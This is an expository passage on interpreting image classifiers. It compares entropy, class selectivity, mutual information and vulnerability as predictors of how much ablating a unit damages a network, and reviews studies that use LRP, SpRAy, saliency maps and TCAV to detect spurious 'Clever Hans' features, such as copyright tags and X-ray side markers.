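These numbers don't show which input features a unit depends on. We couldn't infer from h3's entropy of 1 bit that it follows x1, or from h1's class selectivity of 1 that it detects whether x1 and x2 are both +1. Connecting a unit to the inputs requires a separate calculation. For example, Knauer and Rodner list the three input features that have the most mutual information with a unit's activation when the concept is present. For the unit associated with congenital abnormalities, these were earlier admissions to intensive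 care, heart rate and an underactive thyroid.

Such a list shows what the unit's activation is associated with, but not what the unit responds to. In the small classifier, h3 has 1 bit of mutual information with each of x1 and its copy x3, so the list wouldn't distinguish them. Changing the inputs does, because flipping x1 while x3 stays fixed switches h3 on or off, but flipping x3 has no effect on it. For a large network, one can apply Integrated Gradients or another attribution method to the unit's activation instead of the class score, with the same choices of baseline and replacement values as before.

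An explanation of the classifier must also show how the unit affects the output. Ablation experiments test this by fixing the unit's activation and measuring how much the network's performance drops. In the small classifier, x1 affects the predicted class only through h1 and h2, which both have lower entropy than h3.

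## Do units with high entropy or class selectivity matter more to the classifier?

In the small classifier, ablating each unit in turn by fixing its activation at zero gives these results:

| Unit | Activation entropy (bits) | Class selectivity | Accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.811 | 1 | 75% |
| h2 | 0.811 | 1 | 75% |
| h3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Without h1, the network misclassifies (1, 1) as -1, and without h2 it does the same to (-1, -1). Removing h3 changes nothing. Class selectivity identifies the units that matter here, while entropy ranks h3 first. Neither measure is this clear-cut in trained networks.

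The damage also depends on which value replaces the unit's activation. If h1 were always 1 instead of 0, the network would predict class +1 for every input, and accuracy would fall to 50%. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero, so they used zero. Amjad and colleagues couldn't reproduce this in general. Fixing units at their average sometimes did less damage, depending on the type of unit, the training method and the order of removal.

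### One unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues tested a fully connected network trained on MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They computed each unit's class selectivity on test images, ablated the unit, and recorded how much the test loss rose.

In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network it was -0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. On ImageNet, removing selective feature maps did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Replacing class selectivity with mutual information gave similar results.

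Most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from its early layers. In the later layers, selectivity and damage from ablation were unrelated. Ablation also did more damage in the early layers in general, although their units were less selective.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that class selectivity is a poor predictor of importance, and their results support this. They also suggested that highly selective units may harm the network. Removing a harmful unit would lower the loss. A negative correlation between selectivity and importance doesn't show that this happens, because a unit can matter less than others and still be useful.

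Networks that depend heavily on individual units tend to do worse on new images, even though selectivity doesn't identify the units they depend on. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on partly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and then ablated, or removed, more and more units in random order. These networks lost training accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks trained under different settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

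### Damage to single classes

Average accuracy can hide a large loss in one class. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the single-unit test on two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, but recorded the drop in accuracy for each class separately. They trained the networks on ImageNet and on Places, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

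One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In that layer, removing a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the units, but never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

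These results are compatible because overall accuracy is the average over the classes. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Some classes also gained slightly when a unit was removed, which offset part of the loss.

The largest drop in accuracy among 365 classes will usually be above zero by chance, so a small drop means little. But the validation set had 200 images per class, so a 23-point drop in one class is a net loss of 46 correct answers, which is hard to attribute to chance. The most affected classes also matched what the units responded to.

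Class selectivity looks like a much better guide to a unit's importance by this standard. Zhou and colleagues found that removing highly selective units from AlexNet reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units, as in the earlier experiment, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. The damage is also concentrated in one class in the small classifier, where removing h1 lowers accuracy on class +1 from 100% to 50% and leaves class -1 at 100%.

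They then looked for groups of units that support one class, by repeatedly removing whichever unit lowered that class's accuracy most. On average, removing five of these units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. Part of this difference arises because the method selects units whose removal does the most damage, but the result still shows that much of a class's accuracy can depend on a few units.

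*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some units that mattered to most classes, some that mattered only to particular classes, and some that didn't matter at all. A unit that matters to most classes can be important even if its class selectivity is low.

### Many units at once, and Simpson's paradox

Removing one unit often has little effect because other units can compensate. Amjad and colleagues therefore ranked units by entropy, mutual information with the class, or KL selectivity, then removed them cumulatively from the bottom or the top and measured the test error as they went. If a measure reflects importance, removing low-ranked units first should increase the error less than removing units at random, and removing high-ranked units first should increase it more.

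They trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, and networks with four hidden layers of 250 or 500 units on CIFAR-10. They averaged results over 50 networks per setting (35 for CIFAR-10) to reduce the influence of chance.

Ranking all the units of a digit network together by entropy or mutual information and removing the lowest first did more damage than removing units at random. The difference was small in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and large in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

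Within single layers of relu networks, the result reversed. Removing units with low mutual information generally did less damage than removing random units, and removing units with high mutual information did more. KL selectivity usually showed the same pattern, but in the second layer of the clothing networks, for example, removing the units with the lowest KL selectivity did more damage than removing random ones. Entropy also showed the pattern in the first layer of those networks, but less strongly than the other two measures.

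The reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose that two units in an early layer have 0.1 and 0.2 bits of information about the class, and that removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points, respectively. Two units in a later layer have 0.7 and 0.8 bits, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 3 points. Within each layer, removing the more informative unit lowers accuracy more, but across all four units the rank correlation between information and accuracy lost is -0.6.

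A two-layer version of the small classifier shows why early units can matter so much while carrying little information about the class. Its first layer computes a = relu(x1) and b = relu(x2). Its second layer computes c = relu(a + b - 1) and d = relu(1 - a - b), and the score is 2·c + 2·d - 1. This network gives the same scores as the original on all four inputs, and c and d have the same activations as h1 and h2.

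| Unit | Layer | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information with the class (bits) | Class selectivity | Accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| c | 2 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 1 | 75% |
| d | 2 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 1 | 75% |

Units c and d detect the class from the outputs of a and b. Neither a nor b alone carries any information about the class, yet removing either reduces the network to guessing. Amjad and colleagues explain their whole-network result in the same way. In most of their digit and clothing networks, entropy and mutual information rose from the first layer to the second, so when they removed the lowest-ranked units across the whole network, they removed mainly first-layer units, on which all later layers depended. They advise against comparing these measures across layers.

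Part of the success within layers may come simply from distinguishing active units from inactive ones. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of the 250 units were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing all the others had almost no effect. Entropy can separate the two groups because an inactive unit has zero entropy, but that doesn't show that it can rank the active units by importance.

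The pattern also does not hold in some kinds of network. With sigmoid units, all three measures were at best weakly related to damage. Networks trained with both dropout and batch normalization withstood random ablation better, but removing high-ranked or low-ranked units made little difference. Amjad and colleagues suggest that this combination makes the deeper layers more redundant. Since many modern image classifiers use batch normalization, the favourable result for relu networks may not apply to them.

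### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation tests a network that learned to work with the unit in place. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training loss:

loss = usual loss - α · (average class selectivity)

The average runs over the units of each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer. A negative α makes selectivity costly, so training reduces it, and a positive α encourages it. They trained 20 networks for each setting and obtained these results when they reduced selectivity:

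| Network | Data | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | +2 points |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 3 times | None detectable |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times | None |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | About 20 times | About -2 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 5 times | -0.5 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 10 times | About -1 point |

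Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested. At α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell from about 52% to about 25%.

A network could lower the penalty by spreading a selective signal over several units, so that no single unit looks selective. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums of activations with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In the other layers, then, the networks had not merely spread the signal over more units.

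These experiments show that image classifiers can do well with much less selectivity than they normally learn, but an ordinary network may still rely on its selective units. A network trained without selective units may learn another solution, just as a network retrained without x1 can use x3.

Selective units may also matter mainly at the start of training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs (passes through the training data) on ImageNet. Average selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

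They ablated units at different stages of training, either in random order or starting with the most selective. Removing selective units from the early and middle layers generally did more damage in the first epochs than later, though one of the three groups of layers showed this less clearly. But even in the first epochs, random removal did more damage than removing the most selective units. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more damage than random removal throughout training.

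The ResNet-50 results seem to conflict with Amjad and colleagues' finding that selective units matter more within a layer. But each group contains several layers, so differences between layers could still affect the ranking. ResNets also normally use batch normalization, and Amjad and colleagues found no clear relationship in networks trained with it.

Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers with α = -20. Accuracy remained well below normal throughout training when the penalty applied from the start, but networks penalised only after one epoch or later performed almost as well as unpenalised ones. Encouraging selectivity in the first epochs didn't help. The researchers speculate that the network at first behaves almost like a linear model, so later layers can use selective features from early layers as a crude shortcut.

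The timing effect is striking, but such a strong penalty may have disrupted learning in other ways. An average selectivity of 0.35, the normal level in Leavitt and Morcos's ResNet18, would add 7 to the loss at this setting, about as much as the usual loss of an untrained network with 1,000 classes (6.9). With α = -1, penalizing selectivity from the beginning made little difference. The experiment therefore shows that forcing selectivity down hard in the first epoch impairs training, but it does not show conclusively that the lack of selectivity is the reason.

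### Why single-unit measures fail

Entropy, mutual information and selectivity describe a unit by itself, while the damage from ablating it also depends on what the other units provide. These measures can therefore overestimate a unit's importance when other units carry the same information (redundancy), and underestimate it when the unit is more informative in combination with others than alone (synergy).

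The small classifier shows the effect of redundancy if h1 is replaced with two identical copies, each with an output weight of 2. Each copy scores as high as h1 did, but removing either leaves accuracy at 100%, because the other still keeps the classifier's score at (1, 1) above zero. Removing both lowers accuracy to 75%. Ablating units one at a time would therefore make both copies look unimportant. Amjad and colleagues cite a digit classifier in which removing two units together often did more damage than the two separate removals combined.

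They found signs of heavy redundancy in the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks. To destroy the network's ability to classify, they had to remove about 250 of the layer's 500 units, starting with the highest-ranked. Yet 100 of those 250 units were enough for full accuracy. In such a layer, a unit with a high score carries useful information, but the network may classify just as well without it.

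Synergy makes important units look useless, as with a and b in the two-layer network. Amjad and colleagues suspect a similar effect in the first layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, where units had high entropy but little information about the class. Removing these units in order of their scores had almost the same effect as removing them at random.

The rise in mutual information with depth also suggests redundancy. A layer as a whole can't contain more information about the class than the layer before it, because its activations depend only on that layer. So if single units become more informative, some of that information must either have been available only from combinations of units in earlier layers or now appear in several units at once.

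Another weakness of KL selectivity is that it records only the class a unit separates best. If one class is very easy to recognise, the highest-ranked units might all detect that class. Keeping only those units would leave a network that can't distinguish the other classes from each other.

### Vulnerability: the information that only one unit provides

A better measure would count only the information that disappears when a unit does. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025, updated 2026), in *Shannon observables*, define such a measure and call it vulnerability. In their notation, X_i is the activation of unit i, X stands for all the units in the layer, X_-i for all of them except unit i, and Y for the class:

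v_i = I(X_i; Y | X_-i) / I(X; Y)

The numerator is the information about the class that unit i adds when the activations of the layer's other units are known. The denominator is the whole layer's information about the class. Vulnerability is 0 when the other units contain all the information that unit i does, and 1 when all the layer's information depends on unit i.

In the small classifier, the three units together provide 1 bit of information about the class. Without h1, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, -1) look the same, since both have h2 = 0 and h3 = 1, but they belong to different classes. One of these two inputs occurs half of the time, and the class can then only be guessed, so removing h1 loses 0.5 bits. The vulnerability of h1 is therefore 0.5. The vulnerability of h2 is also 0.5, and that of h3 is 0 because h1 and h2 alone determine the class. These values match the ablation results of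 75%, 75% and 100%.

In the two-layer network, a and b each have a vulnerability of 1, and c and d each have a vulnerability of 0.69. Removing a or b also does more damage than removing c or d, so vulnerability ranks the units correctly across layers, unlike mutual information and class selectivity.

Two averages describe a whole layer. Adding up the vulnerabilities gives the average number of units on which a piece of information critically depends. Adding up the mutual information of the single units and dividing by I(X; Y) gives the average number of units from which a piece of information can be read directly. For three identical units that each determine the class, the first average is 0 and the second is 3. If the class depends on whether an odd number of three independent on/off units are on, the first is 3 and the second is 0. The number of calculations needed for each average grows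 only in proportion to the number of units, whereas a full breakdown into every kind of redundancy and synergy soon becomes impossible as units are added.

### From lost information to lost accuracy

Gutknecht and colleagues prove that vulnerability sets a minimum for the error after ablation:

1. An ablated unit has the same activation for every input, so the later layers can learn about the class only from the remaining units.
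2. The uncertainty about the class therefore rises from H(Y | X) to H(Y | X) + v_i·I(X; Y). No later calculation can reduce it again.
3. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the lowest error rate p that is compatible with this uncertainty. With M equally or unequally common classes, p must satisfy

h(p) + p · log₂(M - 1) ≥ H(Y | X) + v_i·I(X; Y)

Here h(p) = -p·log₂ p - (1 - p)·log₂(1 - p), and the formula applies up to the error rate of uniform guessing, 1 - 1/M. The right-hand side increases with v_i, so the minimum error does too. For h1 in the small classifier, the right-hand side is 0.5 bits and the minimum error is 11%. The actual error after ablation is 25%, so the bound holds but is loose.

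The bound is exact for a different measure of damage, cross-entropy. If one ablated the unit and then refitted the later layers perfectly, the cross-entropy would be H(Y | X) + v_i·I(X; Y). An ablation experiment doesn't refit the later layers, so they may fail to use information that is still available. Vulnerability doesn't measure this second part of the damage.

This second part can account for the whole effect. Suppose we add a copy of h1 to the small classifier, with an output weight of zero. The vulnerability of h1 falls from 0.5 to 0, because the copy contains the same information. Removing h1 still lowers accuracy to 75%, because the copy doesn't affect the output.

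The opposite mismatch can also occur. If we set the output weight of h2 to zero, the network's accuracy is 75% and removing h2 changes nothing, but its vulnerability is still 0.5. The theorem gives a lower bound on the error after ablation, and this network's error was already above that bound before h2 was removed. Vulnerability therefore measures whether information is replaceable, regardless of whether the network uses it.

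### How well vulnerability predicts damage

Gutknecht and colleagues tested the measure on ten networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had five hidden layers, three of them with only five units. Activations could take only eight values, so there was no need to choose bins. The networks averaged 95.5% accuracy on test images.

They ablated each unit in the three five-unit layers and compared the drop in test accuracy with vulnerability and several common measures of importance. The table gives the rank correlations, with 50 units per layer.

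| Measure | First five-unit layer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 0.40 | -0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average absolute activation | 0.24 | -0.20 | 0.29 |
| Size of incoming weights | 0.36 | -0.25 | 0.27 |
| Size of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Activation times gradient of the loss | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Only vulnerability had a clear positive correlation with damage in all three layers. The standard deviation, which, like entropy, measures how much a unit's activation varies, predicted damage moderately well in one layer but not in the others. Gutknecht and colleagues point out that most units in these networks were active for almost every image and close to the limits of their range, so their activation statistics differed little. They didn't test entropy, mutual information or class selectivity, so the comparison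 doesn't directly show how well those measures would have predicted damage.

They also trained further networks to be less vulnerable by switching off one random unit of a five-unit layer at each training step. This reduced the layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold and left accuracy almost unchanged. Removing one unit from such a layer then lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks. The training evidently made the units replaceable and enabled the network to use the replacements.

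These correlations are limited evidence about ordinary classifiers because the layers are tiny. Five units with eight possible values have 32,768 joint states, but ten units would have more than a billion. With only 60,000 training images, any nine of the ten units might identify almost every image, and therefore its class, so every unit would have a vulnerability near zero. When Gutknecht and colleagues analysed a network that reconstructs photographs of faces, with up to 2,048 units in a layer, vulnerability was indeed zero up to numerical error in all layers of its main version. Vulnerability then can't rank the units, even if removing some would do much more damage than removing others.

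In wide layers, it might be better to study groups of units. In the small classifier with an unused copy of h1, h1 and its copy have a vulnerability of 0.5 together but 0 individually. However, the number of possible groups grows so fast that one would need another way to choose which units to test together.

### Are large weights more important?

The size of a unit's weights is easier to compute than any of these measures because it requires no data, but the evidence that it indicates importance is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that removing units with larger weights did more damage both to overall accuracy and to single classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* also found that the distribution of a unit's incoming weights indicates its importance. In the five-unit layers, by contrast, the correlation for incoming weights changed sign from one layer to the next.

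One reason for caution is that weights can change without changing the network's scores, as in the earlier rescaling of h1. A unit can also have large incoming weights even if later layers don't use its output. In the small classifier, the weights from x1 to h1 and from x1 to h3 are both 1. Zeroing the weight into h3 has no effect, while zeroing the weight into h1 keeps h1 off and lowers accuracy to 75%.

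Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, examined single weights instead of whole units. They call each weight a "neuron", so removing a "neuron" in their experiments cuts a single connection. Their experiments test the common assumption that large weights matter most, but can't show which units matter. They used LeNet-5 (a small early image classifier), ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with CIFAR-10 and the larger photographs of Mini-ImageNet.

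They first ranked the weights by absolute size and by how much accuracy dropped when each one was set to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by at most about 25%, which is low but still two and a half times the 10% expected by chance. In large networks, removing one weight changes accuracy so little that the second ranking is partly noise, which would also reduce the overlap.

They then grouped the weights into tenths by size and altered all the weights in one tenth at a time. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding the same constant to the largest tenth lowered accuracy by 45 points, compared with 6 for a random tenth. Dividing the largest tenth by a constant lowered accuracy by 79 points, compared with 3 for a random tenth. The first comparison is fairer, because division changes large weights by larger amounts. As a group, the largest weights clearly matter more than others, even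 though size is a poor guide to how much each one matters.

In the last experiment, Chen and colleagues set a tenth of the weights to zero, kept them there, and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. The networks recovered from losing any tenth except the one containing the largest weights. When the researchers divided that tenth into narrower bands, lasting damage to the ResNets was concentrated around the top 0.1% of weights, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing the other bands.

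The size of this lasting damage is unclear. The abstract reports accuracy 10% to 20% below normal, but the results describe both ResNets falling to about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs, and they acknowledge that removing the largest weights may leave the network with too little capacity to relearn the task.

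## Can these explanations reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong input?

A classifier can do well on test data by relying on a spurious feature, one that predicts the class in those data but has no proper connection with the class. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem if the test data contain the same feature. Explanations have exposed this reliance in several classifiers, but in controlled experiments they have mostly failed when users didn't know what to look for.

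### The copyright tag on the horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 classes of object. One was a convolutional network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that collects statistics about small patches of an image and applies a linear formula to them. The two classifiers recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%.

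The LRP heat maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while those for the Fisher vector classifier mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where some photographs had a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier predicted "horse". Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network's output.

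This well-known example therefore shows a fault in an older kind of model, which the neural network didn't share. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the two differed because the network had already learned from the larger and more varied ImageNet collection, and because the Fisher vector classifier computes separate statistics for fixed areas of the image, which makes it easy to learn what a corner contains.

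### Grouping heat maps with SpRAy

Someone who looks at ten random heat maps of these horses has an 89% chance of seeing at least one photograph with a tag. If only 1% of the photographs had tags, the chance would be about 10%, and it would take about 300 maps to raise it to 95%. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps so that a person need inspect only a few from each group:

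1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 values.
3. Connect each map to the maps most similar to it, and use these connections to divide the maps into groups.
4. Check how clearly the groups separate, and inspect examples from each.

The third step uses a method called spectral clustering. Let w_ij be 1 if maps i and j are connected and 0 if they aren't. These numbers form a matrix W. A second matrix, D, has each map's number of connections on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The method computes the eigenvalues of

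L = D - W

which are the numbers λ for which L·v = λ·v has a solution v other than zero. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups.

Suppose there are four maps, with map 1 connected to map 2 and map 3 connected to map 4, both with strength 1. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros show that there are two groups. Real groups are rarely completely separate. If maps 2 and 3 are also connected, with strength 0.1, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one is exactly zero, but the large gap after the second still indicates two groups. SpRAy identifies such gaps in the eigenvalues of a rescaled version of L.

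For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, SpRAy found four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, and another hurdles and other surroundings of equestrian sport. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because its position in the shrunken map depends on the photograph's shape. Clustering the photographs instead of the maps didn't separate out the tags. Like GAM, SpRAy groups local explanations, but it compares where the relevance lies in the image instead of how the explanations rank named features.

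SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected its heat maps by hand. The network takes square images, so they had padded non-square photographs with pixels copied from the border. For aeroplanes in flight, this padding was often plain blue. One group of aeroplane heat maps highlighted the padding instead of the aeroplane.

To confirm this, they filled the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, while plain sky blue lowered it only slightly. In photographs without aeroplanes, strips of a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score. The network was therefore using the strips, although they weren't its main evidence for most aeroplanes.

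SpRAy can't determine whether a group of maps reflects a mistake, so a person has to judge whether, for example, hurdles are acceptable evidence of a horse. SpRAy may also miss a spurious feature that appears in a different place in each image, because the maps would not resemble one another. If every image of a class has the feature, there may be only one group, although any single map could then reveal the problem.

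*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts SpRAy to larger collections by plotting the maps in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tests SpRAy on handwritten digits, with half of the zeros coloured red and all other digits white. SpRAy divided the zeros into two groups, one that the network recognised by colour and one by shape. It clearly succeeded, but this test was easier than the aeroplanes because the researchers had planted the colour themselves.

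### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Similar faults can affect medical classifiers. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network using the same approach as several published systems. Its 408 COVID-19 images came from scientific publications and other online sources, while its 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources could therefore help the network predict the diagnosis.

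The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models showed a similar drop. The drop remained when DeGrave, Janizek and Lee counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. A network trained on the Spanish images, whose positive and negative cases came from the same region, also did badly on the first collection.

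This comparison didn't identify the cause of the problem it revealed, but saliency maps suggested some possible causes. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted image edges, arrows, and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Radiologists don't normally use those edges, arrows, or markers to detect COVID-19.

For a broader view, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) to redraw negative X-rays to look like the positive ones, and the reverse. The GANs changed the brightness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also often added or removed side markers and changed the image borders. These changes show how the two collections differ, which isn't necessarily what the classifier uses. However, the classifier reliably changed its prediction for the redrawn images, so the GANs must have altered most of what it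 relied on.

The strongest evidence came from changing one feature at a time. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, so editing alone doesn't explain the result. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the network used the patient's position.

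They also warn that testing a classifier at another hospital may not reveal every spurious feature. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex from either hospital's X-rays. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, the network can use sex to improve its predictions at both without detecting any sign of disease.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They base this estimate on the drop in performance on the Spanish images and on the assumption that spurious features account for some of the remaining performance. The marker swaps don't establish this conclusion, because they show that the markers matter but not how much accuracy depends on them.

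### When nobody suspects the feature

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) considered a user who receives a finished classifier and doesn't know what might be wrong with it. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. For some networks, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

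They used a "spurious score" to check which networks relied on these signals. They took images that didn't contain the signal and that the network assigned to other classes, then added the signal to them. The score is the share of these images that the network then assigned to the signal's class. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three.

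They then compared saliency maps using SSIM, the index of visual similarity. They describe values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network, tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
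| Normal network, tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious against normal network, images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Spurious network, blurred images, against a map of the blurred area alone | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The first row shows that the maps can reveal a visible tag if the user inspects images that have one. But in the second row, maps of normal networks also highlighted the tag, although those networks hardly used it. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps of the normal network matched the tag better than those of the spurious network (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test whether the network relies on it, but does not prove that it does. The maps did not reveal the blur, even in images that contained it.

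The third row represents a user who has only images without the tag. For Guided Backpropagation, the maps of the two networks were very similar, so the user would get no warning from them. For the other methods, the similarity was low, but Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps didn't reveal the tag. The low values are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the maps of two normal networks are. Binder and colleagues pointed out that SSIM also gives low values to noisy maps. In practice, a user with one network has no normal network for comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

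Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when those were among the concepts tested, but it didn't detect reliance on the blur. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as parts of the hand, its results for spurious and normal networks weren't significantly different.

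The third kind of explanation lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. When the network relied on a spurious input, more of these images belonged to the correct class. A user could mistake this for a sign that the network was working well.

Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some were told about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

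| Information shown | Normal classifier, not told | Normal classifier, told | Spurious classifier, not told | Spurious classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who knew about the possible signals and saw TCAV results rejected the spurious classifier. Among those who didn't know, explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, which is neutral. The explanations may have encouraged some caution, but people who saw influential training images gave the normal classifier the same rating.

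*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may help detect unknown spurious features. It also compares explanations of spurious and normal networks. Even if these explanations differ, a person who sees those of only one network may not recognise the fault.

The horse and aeroplane discoveries are compatible with these negative results. Lapuschkin and colleagues didn't suspect the tag or the blue strips in advance, but their success depended on having many images that contained them, as well as on a good method.

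### Noticing features without predicting outputs

Users may also need to know when a classifier will make mistakes. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether saliency maps help with this. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs.

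For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's answers. The network had correctly detected the animal in six, missed it in three, and detected an animal that wasn't there in three. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples, and half saw the network's class scores, so some saw both and some saw neither. Nobody saw a map of the photograph itself. Participants earned 50 pence for each correct prediction, on top of a fixed payment.

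Participants who saw maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one photograph in 14. Class scores made no significant difference, and neither maps nor scores affected participants' confidence.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Among those who saw maps, 83.9% of the features listed were things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% among those who didn't. People without maps more often mentioned general properties such as colour and background. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from properties that affect the whole image, like contrast and lighting. This may partly explain why the blur in the previous study was so hard to find.

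Participants were especially bad at predicting the network's mistakes. They predicted its answer for 79.4% of the photographs it classified correctly, but for only 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of the animals it missed. They expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, although it was right on only 6 of the 14 photographs.

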